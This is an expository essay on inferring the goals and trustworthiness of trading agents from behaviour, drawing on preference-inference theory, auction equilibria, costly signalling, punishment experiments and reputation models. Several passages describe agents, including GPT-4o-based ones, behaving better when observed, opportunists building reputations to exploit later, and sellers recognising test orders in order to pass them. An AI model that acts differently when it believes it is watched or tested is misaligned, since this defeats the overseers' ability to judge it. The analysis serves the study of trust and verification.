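P(move | goal, rules) = exp(V(move)) / Σ exp(V(m))

V is the value of a move to an agent with that goal, exp is the exponential function, and the sum is over every move m the rules allow. If the rules allow only one move, the fraction equals 1 for every goal. If they allow two moves and one is worth 2 units more to the agent, the agent picks that one about 88% of the time.

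The assumption matters a great deal, because behaviour alone cannot establish both what an agent wants and how rationally it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for a machine that tries to infer human preferences, but the central argument applies to any agent. They split the agent into a reward function R, which states how much it values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The result is the policy π, a complete description of what the agent does in every situation, so that

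p(R) = π

Even an observer that knows an agent's policy π perfectly cannot work out its reward function R. For any reward function, some planner produces π, since a planner can ignore the reward function it is given.

A seller that always ships may want satisfied customers and plan well. It may want nothing and ship by fixed routine. Or it may want to cheat its customers but always pick the worst action for that purpose. The last explanation works because reversing every value in the reward function, and making the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best, leaves any agent's behaviour unchanged.

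Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the explanation with the shortest description does not rule out such contrived explanations. Given a description of the policy, the "fixed routine" explanation is only slightly longer, and reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of any explanation. This result assumes a reasonable choice of language for the descriptions. They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the contrived ones, and support this with informal arguments about the number and variety of human biases. The conjecture seems weaker for a simple trading program, but the reversed explanation is still available.

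More observation does not necessarily help an observer infer an agent's goals. If the agent acts optimally, watching it in many environments can often narrow them down. But Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, so further observation would add nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show that the same move can fit opposite intentions. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the hand is decided. She may want money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. Inspecting her reasoning might show which is true, provided its parts mean what they seem to mean. Armstrong and Mindermann accept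 that watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would settle the question in practice, but this works only because people already assume a great deal about one another.

They call such assumptions normative. These assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and an observer cannot derive them from behaviour alone, however much it sees. In the Bayesian formula, they supply the probabilities of different planners, without which P(moves | goal, rules) has no definite value. An observer in an open market has some basis for them, because designers usually build trading agents to make money, and an agent that reliably did the opposite of what its owner wanted would probably not last long. If the observer assumes that a seller pursues its owner's profit reasonably well, it can disregard the perverse seller.

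An observer that wrongly assumes noisy rationality can become confident in a mistake, because noisy rationality treats errors as random and a repeated error therefore looks like a preference. Suppose a programming fault makes a shopping agent always pick the first offer on a list. The observer will conclude, more firmly with each purchase, that the agent likes whichever seller is at the top. Some researchers infer an agent's goals together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, but this works only if the right bias is among the candidates they include.

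All the explanations fit the observed behaviour equally well, so the choice between them does not matter if the observer only wants to predict more of the same behaviour. They can lead to different predictions when the agent faces a situation outside the record.

### What a bid of 40 indicates

Auctions show how much an observer can learn once it adds such assumptions. Suppose an auctioneer receives a sealed bid of 40 and wants to know what the item is worth to the bidder.

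In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, a bidder that cares only about its own profit does best to bid its value whatever its rivals do, so a bid of 40 indicates a value of 40.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidding one's full value then guarantees a profit of zero, so bidders bid less. To work out how much less, suppose that there are two bidders, that each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. If the rival bids half its value, its bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. A bid of b, up to 50, therefore wins with probability b/50, and a bidder with value v has an expected profit of

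(v − b) × b/50

This is largest when b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is thus the best reply to a rival that does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both to do so. A bidder with a value of 80 bids 40, wins 80% of the time and makes 40 when it wins, for an average profit of 32. Bidding 30 would make 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, and bidding 50 would always win but make only 30. In this auction, a bid of 40 indicates a value of 80.

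Ramchurn and colleagues call bidding below one's value the dominant strategy in a first-price auction, but the best amount depends on the rival. A bidder that knew its rival would bid 10 should bid just over 10. The auctioneer's inference therefore depends on what the bidder expects of others as well as on what it wants, and a different assumption changes the answer:

| Auction | Assumption about the bidder | Value that a bid of 40 indicates |
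|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Cares only about its own profit | 40 |
| Second-price | Will risk a loss to make its rival pay more | Less than 40 |
| First-price, two bidders | Risk-neutral and bids the equilibrium amount | 80 |
| First-price, three bidders | Risk-neutral and bids the equilibrium amount | 60 |
| First-price | Bids its full value without considering the payment rule | 40 |

The second row also shows a hostile aim pursued within the rules. The last row is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a shrewd bidder with a value of 80 and a naive bidder with a value of 40 submit the same first-price bid.

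None of these bids shows whether the bidder is honest. In the second-price auction, the payment rule makes a truthful bid of 40 the best choice for both a scrupulous bidder and a swindler who value the item at 40, so the bid shows only how much the bidder values the item. Bidding 40 for an item worth 80 in a first-price auction is not dishonest, because the bid is an offer to pay 40 and not a statement of what the item is worth.

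The auctioneer could learn more about honesty by asking a question that the bidder would gain from answering falsely. For example, it could ask the winner of the first-price auction how much it valued the item, when the winner knows that the answer will set the minimum price at the next sale. An answer of 80 would be some evidence of honesty, because it goes against the winner's interest and matches the value that the bid indicated. An answer of 45 might be a lie, or the bidder might be truthful and not have bid the equilibrium amount.

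## When compliance is evidence of trustworthiness

Compliance with a protocol is evidence that an agent is trustworthy only to the extent that untrustworthy agents would be less likely to comply than trustworthy ones.

Suppose a market has two kinds of seller. Reliable sellers try to deliver even when they could gain by keeping the money, while opportunists deliver only when it pays. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, is

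P(reliable | record) / P(opportunist | record) = [P(record | reliable) / P(record | opportunist)] × [P(reliable) / P(opportunist)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is if the seller is reliable than if it is an opportunist. If the ratio is 1, the record doesn't change the observer's odds, however long and spotless it is.

### Ten deliveries in each market

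This example uses hypothetical delivery rates and assumes that half the sellers are reliable. In both markets, reliable sellers deliver 98% of their orders and lose the rest to accidents. Opportunists in Market A take slightly less care but still deliver 96%, because they are paid only on delivery. In Market B, where they are paid in advance, they deliver only 40%.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
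| Reliable sellers deliver | 98% | 98% |
| Opportunists deliver | 96% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio for one delivery | 1.02 | 2.45 |
| Likelihood ratio for ten deliveries | 1.23 | About 7,800 |
| Probability that the seller is reliable after ten deliveries | About 55% | Over 99.9% |
| The same probability after a single failure and no deliveries | 33% | 3% |

The ratio for one delivery in Market A is 0.98/0.96. If a seller's orders are independent, the ratio for ten deliveries is that number to the tenth power, or 1.23. Even odds therefore become 1.23 to 1, a probability of about 55%. In Market B, the same ten deliveries are more than enough to reach 99%, since a seller needs only six in a row there, compared with 223 in Market A.

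A failure in Market A is more informative than a delivery. Reliable sellers fail 2% of the time and opportunists 4%, so one failure halves the odds that a seller is reliable, and it takes about 34 deliveries to restore them. An observer in a well-enforced market should therefore look for the rare breaches.

These results depend on rates that an observer can rarely measure. If opportunists in Market A deliver 97% of the time instead of 96%, ten deliveries raise the probability only to 53%. If they deliver 99% of the time, perhaps because they are building a reputation to exploit later, ten deliveries lower it to 47%.

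The high figure for Market B also assumes that every opportunist cheats on most orders. Suppose instead that one opportunist in ten behaves like a reliable seller on small orders and waits to steal a large one. Ten small deliveries then raise the probability that a seller is reliable to only about 91%, and further small deliveries can't raise it higher, because patient opportunists complete small orders as often as reliable sellers do.

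### Pooling and separating

Signalling theory, a branch of economics and biology, studies how observers learn about hidden qualities from behaviour. Behaviour is separating if different types of agent act differently, so that an observer can tell them apart, and pooling if all types act alike. Delivery is close to pooling in Market A and much closer to separating in Market B.

A signal distinguishes honest agents from dishonest ones when it is worthwhile only for the honest ones. According to *Cooperating to show that you care*, this can happen if the signal is less burdensome for honest agents or benefits them more. For example, a hungry chick gains more from food than a well-fed one, so begging can be an honest sign of hunger. Even a very burdensome signal doesn't distinguish between agents if it is equally burdensome and equally rewarding for all of them.

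*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) applies this to people who give something up to punish someone for wronging a third person. In the paper's model, an agent is trustworthy if it gains more by cooperating than by defecting when a partner trusts it, and exploitative if it gains more by defecting. Punishing sometimes requires a small sacrifice and sometimes a large one, and a good reputation is worth only the small one. Trustworthy agents face the small sacrifice more often. One reason is that a victim may return the favor to whoever defended it, and the same conditions that make trustworthiness beneficial also make the returned favor more valuable.

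In one of their simulations, the figures imply a 40% chance that a trustworthy agent loses little by punishing and a 10% chance that an exploitative agent does, a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose half the agents are trustworthy, and an observer gains 1 by dealing with a trustworthy agent and loses 2 by dealing with an exploitative one. A punisher is trustworthy with probability 80%, so dealing with it gains the observer 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. An agent that does not punish is trustworthy with probability 40%, so dealing with it loses the observer 0.8 on average. Observers therefore deal only with punishers, which makes punishing worthwhile for an agent that loses little by it.

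If the observer loses 5 instead of 2 to an exploitative partner, it loses 0.2 on average even when dealing with a punisher. Observers then reject everyone, so nobody has a reputational reason to punish. If the observer loses only 0.5 to an exploitative partner, observers do well enough to accept agents that don't punish, so again nobody has a reputational reason to do it. In both cases all the agents act alike, although their characters and what they lose by punishing have not changed.

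### Assurance and discounting

A buyer in Market A who expects delivery because of the payment rule has what *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) calls assurance, a perception that incentives will lead a partner to cooperate. The paper defines trust as a bias in how someone evaluates incomplete information about the partner. This is more specific than a belief that an agent will behave in a trustworthy way, but both concern the partner rather than the incentives. Assurance resembles the system-level trust of Ramchurn and colleagues.

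A buyer that deals only where assurance is available misses better offers elsewhere. Yamagishi and Yamagishi hypothesise that trust helps people leave relationships in which cooperation is assured once staying means giving up too much elsewhere. A buyer that has only ever traded in Market A has good grounds for assurance there, but has learned little about which sellers deserve trust.

The psychologist Harold Kelley's discounting principle describes how observers explain behaviour. It holds that the role of a cause "is discounted if other causes are also present" (quoted in Pirok, 1983, *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*). If a seller would lose its payment by failing to deliver, an observer who knows this should attribute the delivery less to the seller's character. The payment rule makes delivery probable for both trustworthy and untrustworthy sellers,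 which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1.

A buyer that discounts correctly ignores uninformative evidence and does not count it against the seller. Ten deliveries in Market A leave this buyer near its starting estimate of 50%. A buyer that concludes the seller delivered only for the money, and is therefore probably an opportunist, has discounted too much. People often make the opposite mistake, the fundamental attribution error, and attribute behaviour to character when the situation explains it.

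An observer can also allow only for the causes of compliance it knows about. If the buyer wrongly believes that sellers in Market A are paid in advance, it will apply the rates from Market B and become over 99.9% sure that a seller is trustworthy when the seller's record supports only 55%. A penalty clause or close supervision by the seller's owner, if unknown to the buyer, could mislead it in the same way.

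### Keeping a rule at a cost

An observer may learn more from a seller that keeps a promise at a loss. A seller that ships a camera for the agreed 50 after the going price has risen to 70 gives up 20. An opportunist would do this only if it expected to recover more than 20 later, which it might in a market that publishes ratings.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison precise with a model. Agents first decide whether to contribute to a common good. Later partners then decide whether to trust them, and a trusted agent can repay that trust or cheat. Agents differ in patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Contributing means giving up γ, and repaying trust means giving up c. If the next partner's trust is worth b, an agent contributes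 when δb ≥ γ and repays when δb ≥ c. These conditions apply when observers accept no excuses for failing to contribute.

In the model's numerical example, b is 2, γ is 0.5 and c is 1. An agent therefore contributes if its patience is at least 0.25, but repays only if its patience is at least 0.5. Agents with patience between these two values contribute, gain a partner's trust and then cheat. They gave something up by complying earlier, but less than they would have given up by being honest later.

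Some agents in the example face a hardship, which means they must give up more than usual (2) to contribute. Only those with a patience of at least about 0.67 still contribute, and all of them later repay. An observer should therefore compare what an agent has already given up to keep its word with what it could gain by breaking it next. For example, a seller that gave up 20 to keep its word has shown little about what it would do if it could gain 500 by breaking it.

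The patient agents in this model and the trustworthy agents in Jordan and colleagues' model cooperate because it benefits them in the long run. Neither model covers an agent that would keep its word even if doing so left it worse off over its whole career. Good conduct in these models is therefore evidence about an agent's incentives and patience, and it predicts further good conduct only as long as the agent still has enough to gain from being trusted in the future.

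People may also judge someone's trustworthiness by whether they worked out the personal cost before acting. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) argues that people try to appear trustworthy by cooperating without calculating the cost. In online experiments, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) found that helpers who didn't check the cost were more trustworthy than those who did, though evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. Punishers who didn't check the cost were no more trustworthy than those who did.

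A software agent could easily imitate this signal. A buyer can see that a seller agreed to an order without first asking about the cancellation penalty, but the seller may have looked up the penalty beforehand or calculated it in a fraction of a second.

### Punishing violators

Jordan and colleagues tested their model with people who played two games online. In the first, one player decided whether to share money with another, and a third player could pay to punish a refusal. In the second, a new player, the Chooser, decided how much money to send the third player and could make the amount depend on whether that player had punished. The experimenters tripled whatever the Chooser sent, and the third player decided how much to give back.

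Among 397 pairs, Choosers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers. Punishers returned 8 percentage points more than non-punishers did, so the extra trust was somewhat justified.

Punishing is weak evidence about any one person's trustworthiness, because the difference between punishers and non-punishers is small compared with the variation between people. Punishers returned about 45% on average and non-punishers about 37%, with standard deviations of 22 and 26 points. If the returns followed normal distributions, a randomly chosen punisher would return more than a randomly chosen non-punisher only about 60% of the time.

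Punishment became an even weaker signal of trustworthiness when the same person could also help someone directly. After controlling for helping, punishers returned no more than non-punishers, and the share of people who punished fell from 41% to 30%. Helping was much more informative. When it was the only signal available, helpers returned 25 percentage points more than non-helpers. An agent that punishes but passes up a chance to help therefore gives the observer evidence against its trustworthiness as well as for it.

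Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, studied 2,253 online participants and found that people who spent more on punishing or helping later returned more money. Spending nothing on help was a stronger sign of untrustworthiness than spending nothing on punishment. When observers could choose between partners who had spent different amounts, they picked the bigger spender in 63 of 65 cases for helping and 36 of 56 for punishment. The researchers did not preregister their predictions, and only about half of the participants in the main roles answered all the comprehension questions correctly.

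One explanation is that punishment harms somebody and can have hostile or competitive motives. In an open market, a seller that reports a rival for late delivery may be defending the rules or trying to remove the rival, and it may lose nothing if the report is false. Helping a stranger is harder to attribute to such motives.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, repeated the punishment experiment with agents that ran on the language model GPT-4o. An agent could pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had refused to share. Without individual personas, every agent punished, so punishment could not be used to tell which agents were more trustworthy. When the researchers gave the agents different backgrounds and personality traits, only some punished. Those agents returned about 55% of the money entrusted to them, while the others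 returned 45%.

An informative signal helps an observer only if the observer takes it into account. Choosers did not trust punishers more until the researchers prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was. With this prompt, they sent punishers about 50% of their money and non-punishers 41%.

The personas probably account for much of the link between punishing and returning money, because the researchers asked each agent to describe its approach to trust and fairness and fed the answer into its decisions in both games. It is unclear whether trading agents built by different companies would show the same link without such personas.

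An opportunist could also profit by imitating the punishers. If Choosers start with 10 dollars, as the first player does, the extra 9 percentage points come to 90 cents, or 2.70 dollars after tripling. An agent that intended to return nothing could pay 2 dollars to punish and still gain 70 cents.

### Keeping a rule when nobody is watching

An agent that complies when it believes nobody will see cannot be doing so for its reputation. Cross and colleagues found that 64.8% of the agents that expected their next partner to learn whether they had punished did punish, compared with 48.9% of those that expected the decision to stay private. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a quarter of the agents that punished in public would not have done so in private.

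People in the experiment by Batistoni and colleagues also spent about 5 cents more, out of a possible 45, when a future partner would know. In both experiments, then, some agents behaved differently in public than they would have unobserved.

To use this evidence, an observer must see behaviour that the agent believes is hidden. A market could place test orders through accounts that look like those of inexperienced buyers who never leave ratings. Delivering to these accounts is better evidence of trustworthiness than delivering to a well-known reviewer. But an untrustworthy seller can also pass if it recognises the tests, for instance because they all come from new accounts, or if it assumes that any order might be a test and behaves well on all of them. In the second case, the seller is responding to the inspections, so the observer should give its deliveries less weight.

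### Silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if the behaviour it requires has no direct effect on anyone else's welfare, although the people who follow it may consider it very important. Its example is arrow-making among the Awá people of Brazil, who smoke the feathers of their arrows and avoid bright colours, though neither practice seems to improve the arrows. One man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village.

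The model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built does not support the inference that an agent careful enough to keep pointless rules will keep important ones too. In the model, some group members punish every violation they witness and others never do. An outsider, called a scofflaw, obeys a rule only if the group member watching is a punisher. An observer who sees the scofflaw comply can therefore tell with certainty that the group member is a punisher, but learns nothing about the scofflaw's character.

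Silly rules show members how many others enforce the group's rules. Membership is worthwhile if more than half of bystanders are punishers. Suppose a member's experience amounts to 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, so the member estimates from very little evidence that 60% of bystanders are punishers. One encounter with a non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and the member may leave. If the group has many silly rules, the member can watch many more bystanders before much is at stake.

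The researchers simulated groups of 100 in which 60% of members were punishers, but members had become unsure of this. When silly rules governed 90% of interactions and were very easy to enforce, about 75% of groups survived the full run, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% of members were punishers, and leaving was therefore the right choice, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. But if members were already confident about the number of punishers, extra silly rules were a burden with no benefit. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement.

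Silly rules can also show whether an agent can learn a community's rules. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can infer 48 unfamiliar norms, such as writing more than 400 words, from a community's reactions. Because the norms are arbitrary and unlikely to appear in the training data, a model that follows them has probably learned them from the community. This is evidence of competence but not of good intentions, because an opportunist also has reason to learn a community's rules.

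A silly rule can still separate reliable agents from opportunists if following it requires a large sacrifice. In the model by Lie-Panis and colleagues, whether a contribution earns trust depends on how much the contributor gives up, not on how much others benefit, so the results also cover loyalty displays that help nobody. But silly rules help a group judge how well its rules are enforced only when following them takes little sacrifice, and an opportunist can follow such a rule as easily as anyone else. If a market requires a polite greeting in every message, for example, the greetings are very weak evidence of a seller's trustworthiness.

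### Inability and conflicting rules

Violations can also have outside causes, and an observer should discount those that do. Suppose a courier strike in Market B stops 90% of parcels, whoever sends them. A reliable seller then fails to deliver 90.2% of its orders, and an opportunist fails to deliver 96%. One failure lowers the probability that the seller is reliable from 50% to 48% during the strike, but to 3% in a normal week.

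This works if the observer can verify the strike, but many excuses are hard to check. Lie-Panis and colleagues compare a flexible norm, under which observers still trust an agent that appears to have failed because of hardship, with a rigid norm, under which they distrust any agent that failed, whatever its excuse.

Suppose hardship strikes 20% of agents of every kind. 60% of agents contribute unless they face hardship, and later repay trust. Another 20% also contribute unless they face hardship, but later cheat. The last 20% never contribute. If one false excuse in ten succeeds, about 56% of the agents with an accepted excuse will repay trust. If half succeed, only about 43% will. In the model's numerical example, trusting someone is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is at least 50%, so flexibility makes sense in the first case but not in the second. The actual drop is larger, because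 easier excuses also tempt more agents not to contribute.

A rigid norm avoids this problem, but it wrongly rejects some agents that would have repaid and pushes others to comply when everyone would be better off if they did not. A protocol can reduce the need for a rigid norm by making excuses easier to check. For example, a tracking record signed by the courier is better evidence of a delay than the seller's own report that the task failed.

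An agent may also be unable to keep one rule without breaking another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an AI system that can't keep every rule should give up silly rules first, but that a system that treats all rules as equally important will cut back on all of them equally. They did not test this recommendation, but it suggests that an observer might look at which rules an agent gives up first.

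Suppose a seller in Market B loses most of its computing capacity for a day and can either answer price requests within the required minute or process and ship orders that buyers have already paid for. If the market fines slow answers but not slow shipping, an opportunist will answer the requests. A seller that ships the orders and pays the fines will have more recorded violations, but its choice is evidence of reliability because an opportunist would probably not have made it. If the market fines only slow shipping, both reliable and opportunistic sellers will ship, and buyers learn almost nothing from the choice.

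## How trust models learn from protocol records

A trust model uses a record of past dealings to predict how the next one will go. The simplest models only count how many dealings ended well. More complex ones weight each report by its age and source, or learn which kinds of deal an agent tends to complete.

### Counting successes and failures

Suppose a seller delivers each order with some fixed probability θ that the buyer doesn't know. Before seeing any record, the buyer considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to θ^s × (1 − θ)^f. This curve is a beta distribution, and its mean is the buyer's estimate that the next order will arrive:

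estimate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses this formula to rate sellers in online trade. A seller with no record gets 1/2. Seven successes and one failure give 8/10, and ten successes with no failures give 11/12, or about 92%. A seller with no failures needs 98 successes to reach 99%.

The distribution also shows how much evidence supports an estimate. A seller with one success and one failure and a seller with a hundred of each both get 50%. The standard deviation is about 22 percentage points for the first and 3.5 for the second, so the buyer knows much more about the seller with the longer record.

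Jøsang and Ismail let buyers report partial satisfaction, so a camera that arrives late might count as half a success and half a failure. A system can add together reports from several buyers if no transaction is counted twice. It can also give expensive sales more weight, which makes it harder to build a good reputation on trivial ones. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 dollars. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and by making honest sales earlier.

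Because agents change, the system can also discount old reports. When a new report comes in, it multiplies the earlier totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, ten deliveries count as only about 6.5, and the estimate is 88% instead of 92%. If the eleventh order fails, the estimate drops to 77%, compared with 85% without forgetting. The estimate reacts faster, but it never rises above 92%, because even an endless run of deliveries never counts as more than ten.

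The beta estimate has no term for the rules of the market, so ten deliveries give 92% in either Market A or Market B. For Market A, 92% is a reasonable forecast, if a little low, because every kind of seller in the earlier example delivers at least 96% of its orders there. It is a poor forecast for a seller that moves from Market A to Market B. In the earlier example, that seller had a 55% chance of being reliable, so the probability that it delivers its next order in Market B is about 0.55 × 98% + 0.45 × 40%, or 72%.

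### General and situational trust

One response is to keep separate estimates for separate situations. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, an early attempt to give programs a notion of trust, distinguishes general trust in an agent from situational trust, which is trust in that agent for a particular purpose. Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. He computes the trust that agent x has in agent y in situation α as

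T_x(y, α) = U_x(α) × I_x(α) × T̂_x(y)

U is the utility that x expects from the situation, and I is the situation's importance to x. T̂ is an estimate of x's general trust in y, which x bases on similar past situations. Importance ranges from 0 to 1. Utility and trust can also be negative, down to −1, which for trust means complete distrust. Trust never reaches 1, because Marsh no longer considers it trust if it is unquestioning.

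Suppose a buyer's trust in a seller was 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 in three similar purchases. In Marsh's model, a "realist" buyer takes the mean, 0.6, while an optimist takes the highest value and a pessimist the lowest. If the new purchase has a utility of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5, the realist's situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the pessimist's is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The buyer goes ahead if its situational trust exceeds a threshold:

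threshold = perceived risk / (perceived competence + T̂) × I

With a risk of 0.3 and a competence of 0.7, the realist's threshold is about 0.12, so it buys, while the pessimist's is about 0.17, so it declines. Importance multiplies both the trust and the threshold, so it cancels out of the decision unless it also changes the buyer's view of the risk or the seller's competence.

Situational trust rises with the buyer's own expected gain, which doesn't make the seller more likely to ship, so the result is not a probability of delivery. As Marsh acknowledges, the multiplication also gives an odd result when the buyer distrusts the seller and expects to lose from the deal, because the two negative numbers produce positive trust.

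The main difficulty for a buyer deciding across markets is judging which sales count as "similar". If the buyer compares goods and prices, it will count a camera sale in Market A as similar to one in Market B and average it in, but if it compares payment rules, it will leave that sale out. Marsh's formula works with either choice and doesn't determine which is right.

### Four sources of evidence in FIRE

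An agent that has just joined a market has no past dealings of its own to average when it judges other agents. FIRE, a model from Huynh's *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2006), can draw on four sources of information, so an agent usually has at least one of them.

| Source | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | The observer's own dealings with the agent | The observer has none with a stranger |
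| Roles | Rules about relationships, such as trusting agents with the same owner | Someone has to write the rules for each application |
| Witnesses | Ratings that the observer collects from other agents | Witnesses can be hard to find and may lie |
| Certified references | Signed ratings that the observed agent keeps and shows | The agent will show only its best ones |

Each rating in FIRE records the two agents, the interaction, the aspect of the service being rated (such as quality or honesty) and a score from −1 to 1. FIRE averages the scores, giving more weight to recent ratings. If the user sets ratings to lose half their weight in five days, a perfect score from five days ago and the worst possible score from today average −0.33, whereas an unweighted average would be 0.

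Role rules have the same form as ratings, so FIRE can process them the same way. One of Huynh's examples is a rule that an ordinary seller's goods will be slightly worse than promised, with an expected score of −0.2 and a strength of 0.3. Another rule, with a strength of 0.8, is that government sellers deliver the agreed quality.

FIRE also calculates a reliability for each average, which rises with the number and weight of the ratings and falls when they disagree. The model then combines the four averages, weighting each by its reliability and by a coefficient that the user chooses. Suppose a buyer's own experience with a seller averages −0.5 with a reliability of 0.3, while the seller's references average 0.9 with a reliability of 0.8. With equal coefficients, the overall value is 0.52. If the buyer gives its own experience four times the coefficient of the references, the value falls to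 0.06, almost neutral.

References were very useful to newcomers. In a simulated market where 100 agents served 500 others, Huynh found that agents relying on direct experience needed more than 100 dealings to do reasonably well, and even then they did worse than agents using references did after five. But the basic version of FIRE assumes that everyone reports honestly, so Huynh had to add a separate check on the credibility of witnesses and referees.

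That market offered a single kind of service, so a provider could not be reliable for one product and unreliable for another. FIRE's ratings can separate quality from honesty, but they don't record what the parties said during a negotiation or which terms they agreed to.

### Learning from the content of conversations

*A qualitative reputation system for multiagent systems with protocol-based communication* (Serrano, Rovatsos and Botia, 2012) describes a system that uses this missing information. It learns from whole conversations under a protocol, including the terms the parties discussed.

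They represent a protocol as a graph. Each node is a message, and each arrow carries conditions that the sender has to satisfy before sending the next message. In their example, a customer asks a seller for a car with certain characteristics. The seller can provide it if it is in stock, suggest an alternative, or reply that it has nothing to offer. The customer accepts, quits or asks again. Acceptance implies payment, and the seller then reports whether the sale succeeded. No two arrows from the same node lead to the same type of message, so a log matches at most one path through the graph.

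The program turns each past conversation into a list of features, including the seller's identity and the car's price, maintenance cost, safety, number of doors, passenger capacity and luggage space. If the parties exchanged several rounds of offers, the program keeps only the final values. It treats the conditions along the conversation's path as true, on the assumption that agents send a message only when its conditions hold. A seller that offers a car it doesn't have would therefore produce the same features as one that has it.

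The agent that wants the prediction decides which paths count as successes, and the program labels each conversation accordingly. A standard learning algorithm then builds a decision tree. It looks for the feature that best separates successes from failures, divides the conversations by that feature, and repeats the process within each group. These are some of the branches that it learned from 1,000 negotiations:

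| Terms and seller | Prediction | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance cost medium or higher, any seller | Failure | 394 |
| Low maintenance cost, low safety, any seller | Failure | 88, of which 2 wrong |
| Low maintenance cost, medium safety, seller 7 | Success | 62, of which 1 wrong |
| Low maintenance cost, medium safety, low price, seller 3 | Success | 56 |
| Low maintenance cost, medium safety, medium price, seller 3 | Failure | 3 |

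A customer can use the tree to predict whether a given seller will complete a sale on given terms. The score is 1 for success or −1 for failure, multiplied by the prediction's reliability, which is the share of matching past cases that the tree classified correctly. Seller 7 scores 61/62, or 0.98, for a safe enough car that is cheap to maintain. To combine several customers' trees, the program adds their scores and divides by the sum of their reliabilities. If one tree predicts success with a reliability of 0.98 and another predicts failure with a reliability of 0.5, the combined score is 0.48/1.48, or 0.32.

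A witness can hand over its tree, or keep it and only answer questions about it, so customers don't need to share their raw logs. The witness needs to know which paths the customer counts as successes, but the two don't have to agree on a general meaning of "trustworthy".

In the paper's example, every path that does not end in a completed sale counts as a failure, so a seller that honestly replies that it doesn't have the car gets the same label as one that takes the money and doesn't deliver. The prediction therefore doesn't always concern trustworthiness. The method allows more than two labels, so a customer that cares about the difference could label the two cases differently.

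### The simulated car market

Serrano and colleagues tested the system in a simulated market with 50 customers and 10 sellers. Each customer had one of six sets of preferences. Each seller had one of three profiles, which specified the cars it could offer and whether it would behave well when selling them. Sellers with one of these profiles complete sales of cheap cars with low maintenance costs. When asked for a medium-priced car with high safety and medium maintenance costs, they agree to the terms and then follow a randomly chosen path to failure.

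The customers ran up to 25,000 negotiations, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times. Customers with the full system chose the seller with the highest positive score, giving their own tree the same weight as each of the other 49 customers' trees. If no seller had a positive score, they varied their request up to 100 times and then picked a seller at random.

The full system had several competitors. One was random choice. Another counted each customer's own successes and failures with a seller and calculated

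score = 1 − 1 / (1 + s/(2f + 1))

so that ten successes score 0.91, and a single failure on top of them lowers the score to 0.77. A further version used the full trees but only the customer's own experience. The last one used the same learning algorithm but gave it only the identities of customer and seller and the outcome, with no information about the car.

After 100 negotiations, or two per customer, all the methods performed about equally. After 1,000, the full system did far better. Customers that used only their own experience took longer but eventually did just as well, so pooling experience sped up learning but did not improve the final result. The algorithm given no information about the cars did no better than counting, so the advantage came from the content of the conversations, not the learning algorithm.

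This result makes sense given how the sellers behaved. A seller that always delivers cheap cars and never delivers medium-priced ones might have an overall success rate of 50%, which is wrong for both kinds of car. But the researchers built this pattern into the market, and the tree could use the properties that determined the sellers' conduct. The experiment shows that content helps when conduct depends on recorded terms, but not how often real sellers behave that way. Serrano and colleagues accept that the version without content would work well if each seller were consistently good or bad.

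### When sellers change their behaviour

In a second experiment, after 1,000 negotiations, sellers began to cheat on the cars they had been delivering and to deliver the ones they had cheated on. Customers tried several ways of adapting, such as giving old cases less weight or learning from only the latest 500 or 1,000.

The fastest recovery came from a method Serrano and colleagues call incongruence detection. If a prediction turns out to be wrong even though past experience with the same seller and terms supported it, the customer deletes all its earlier cases and starts again. Success rates soon returned to nearly their best level.

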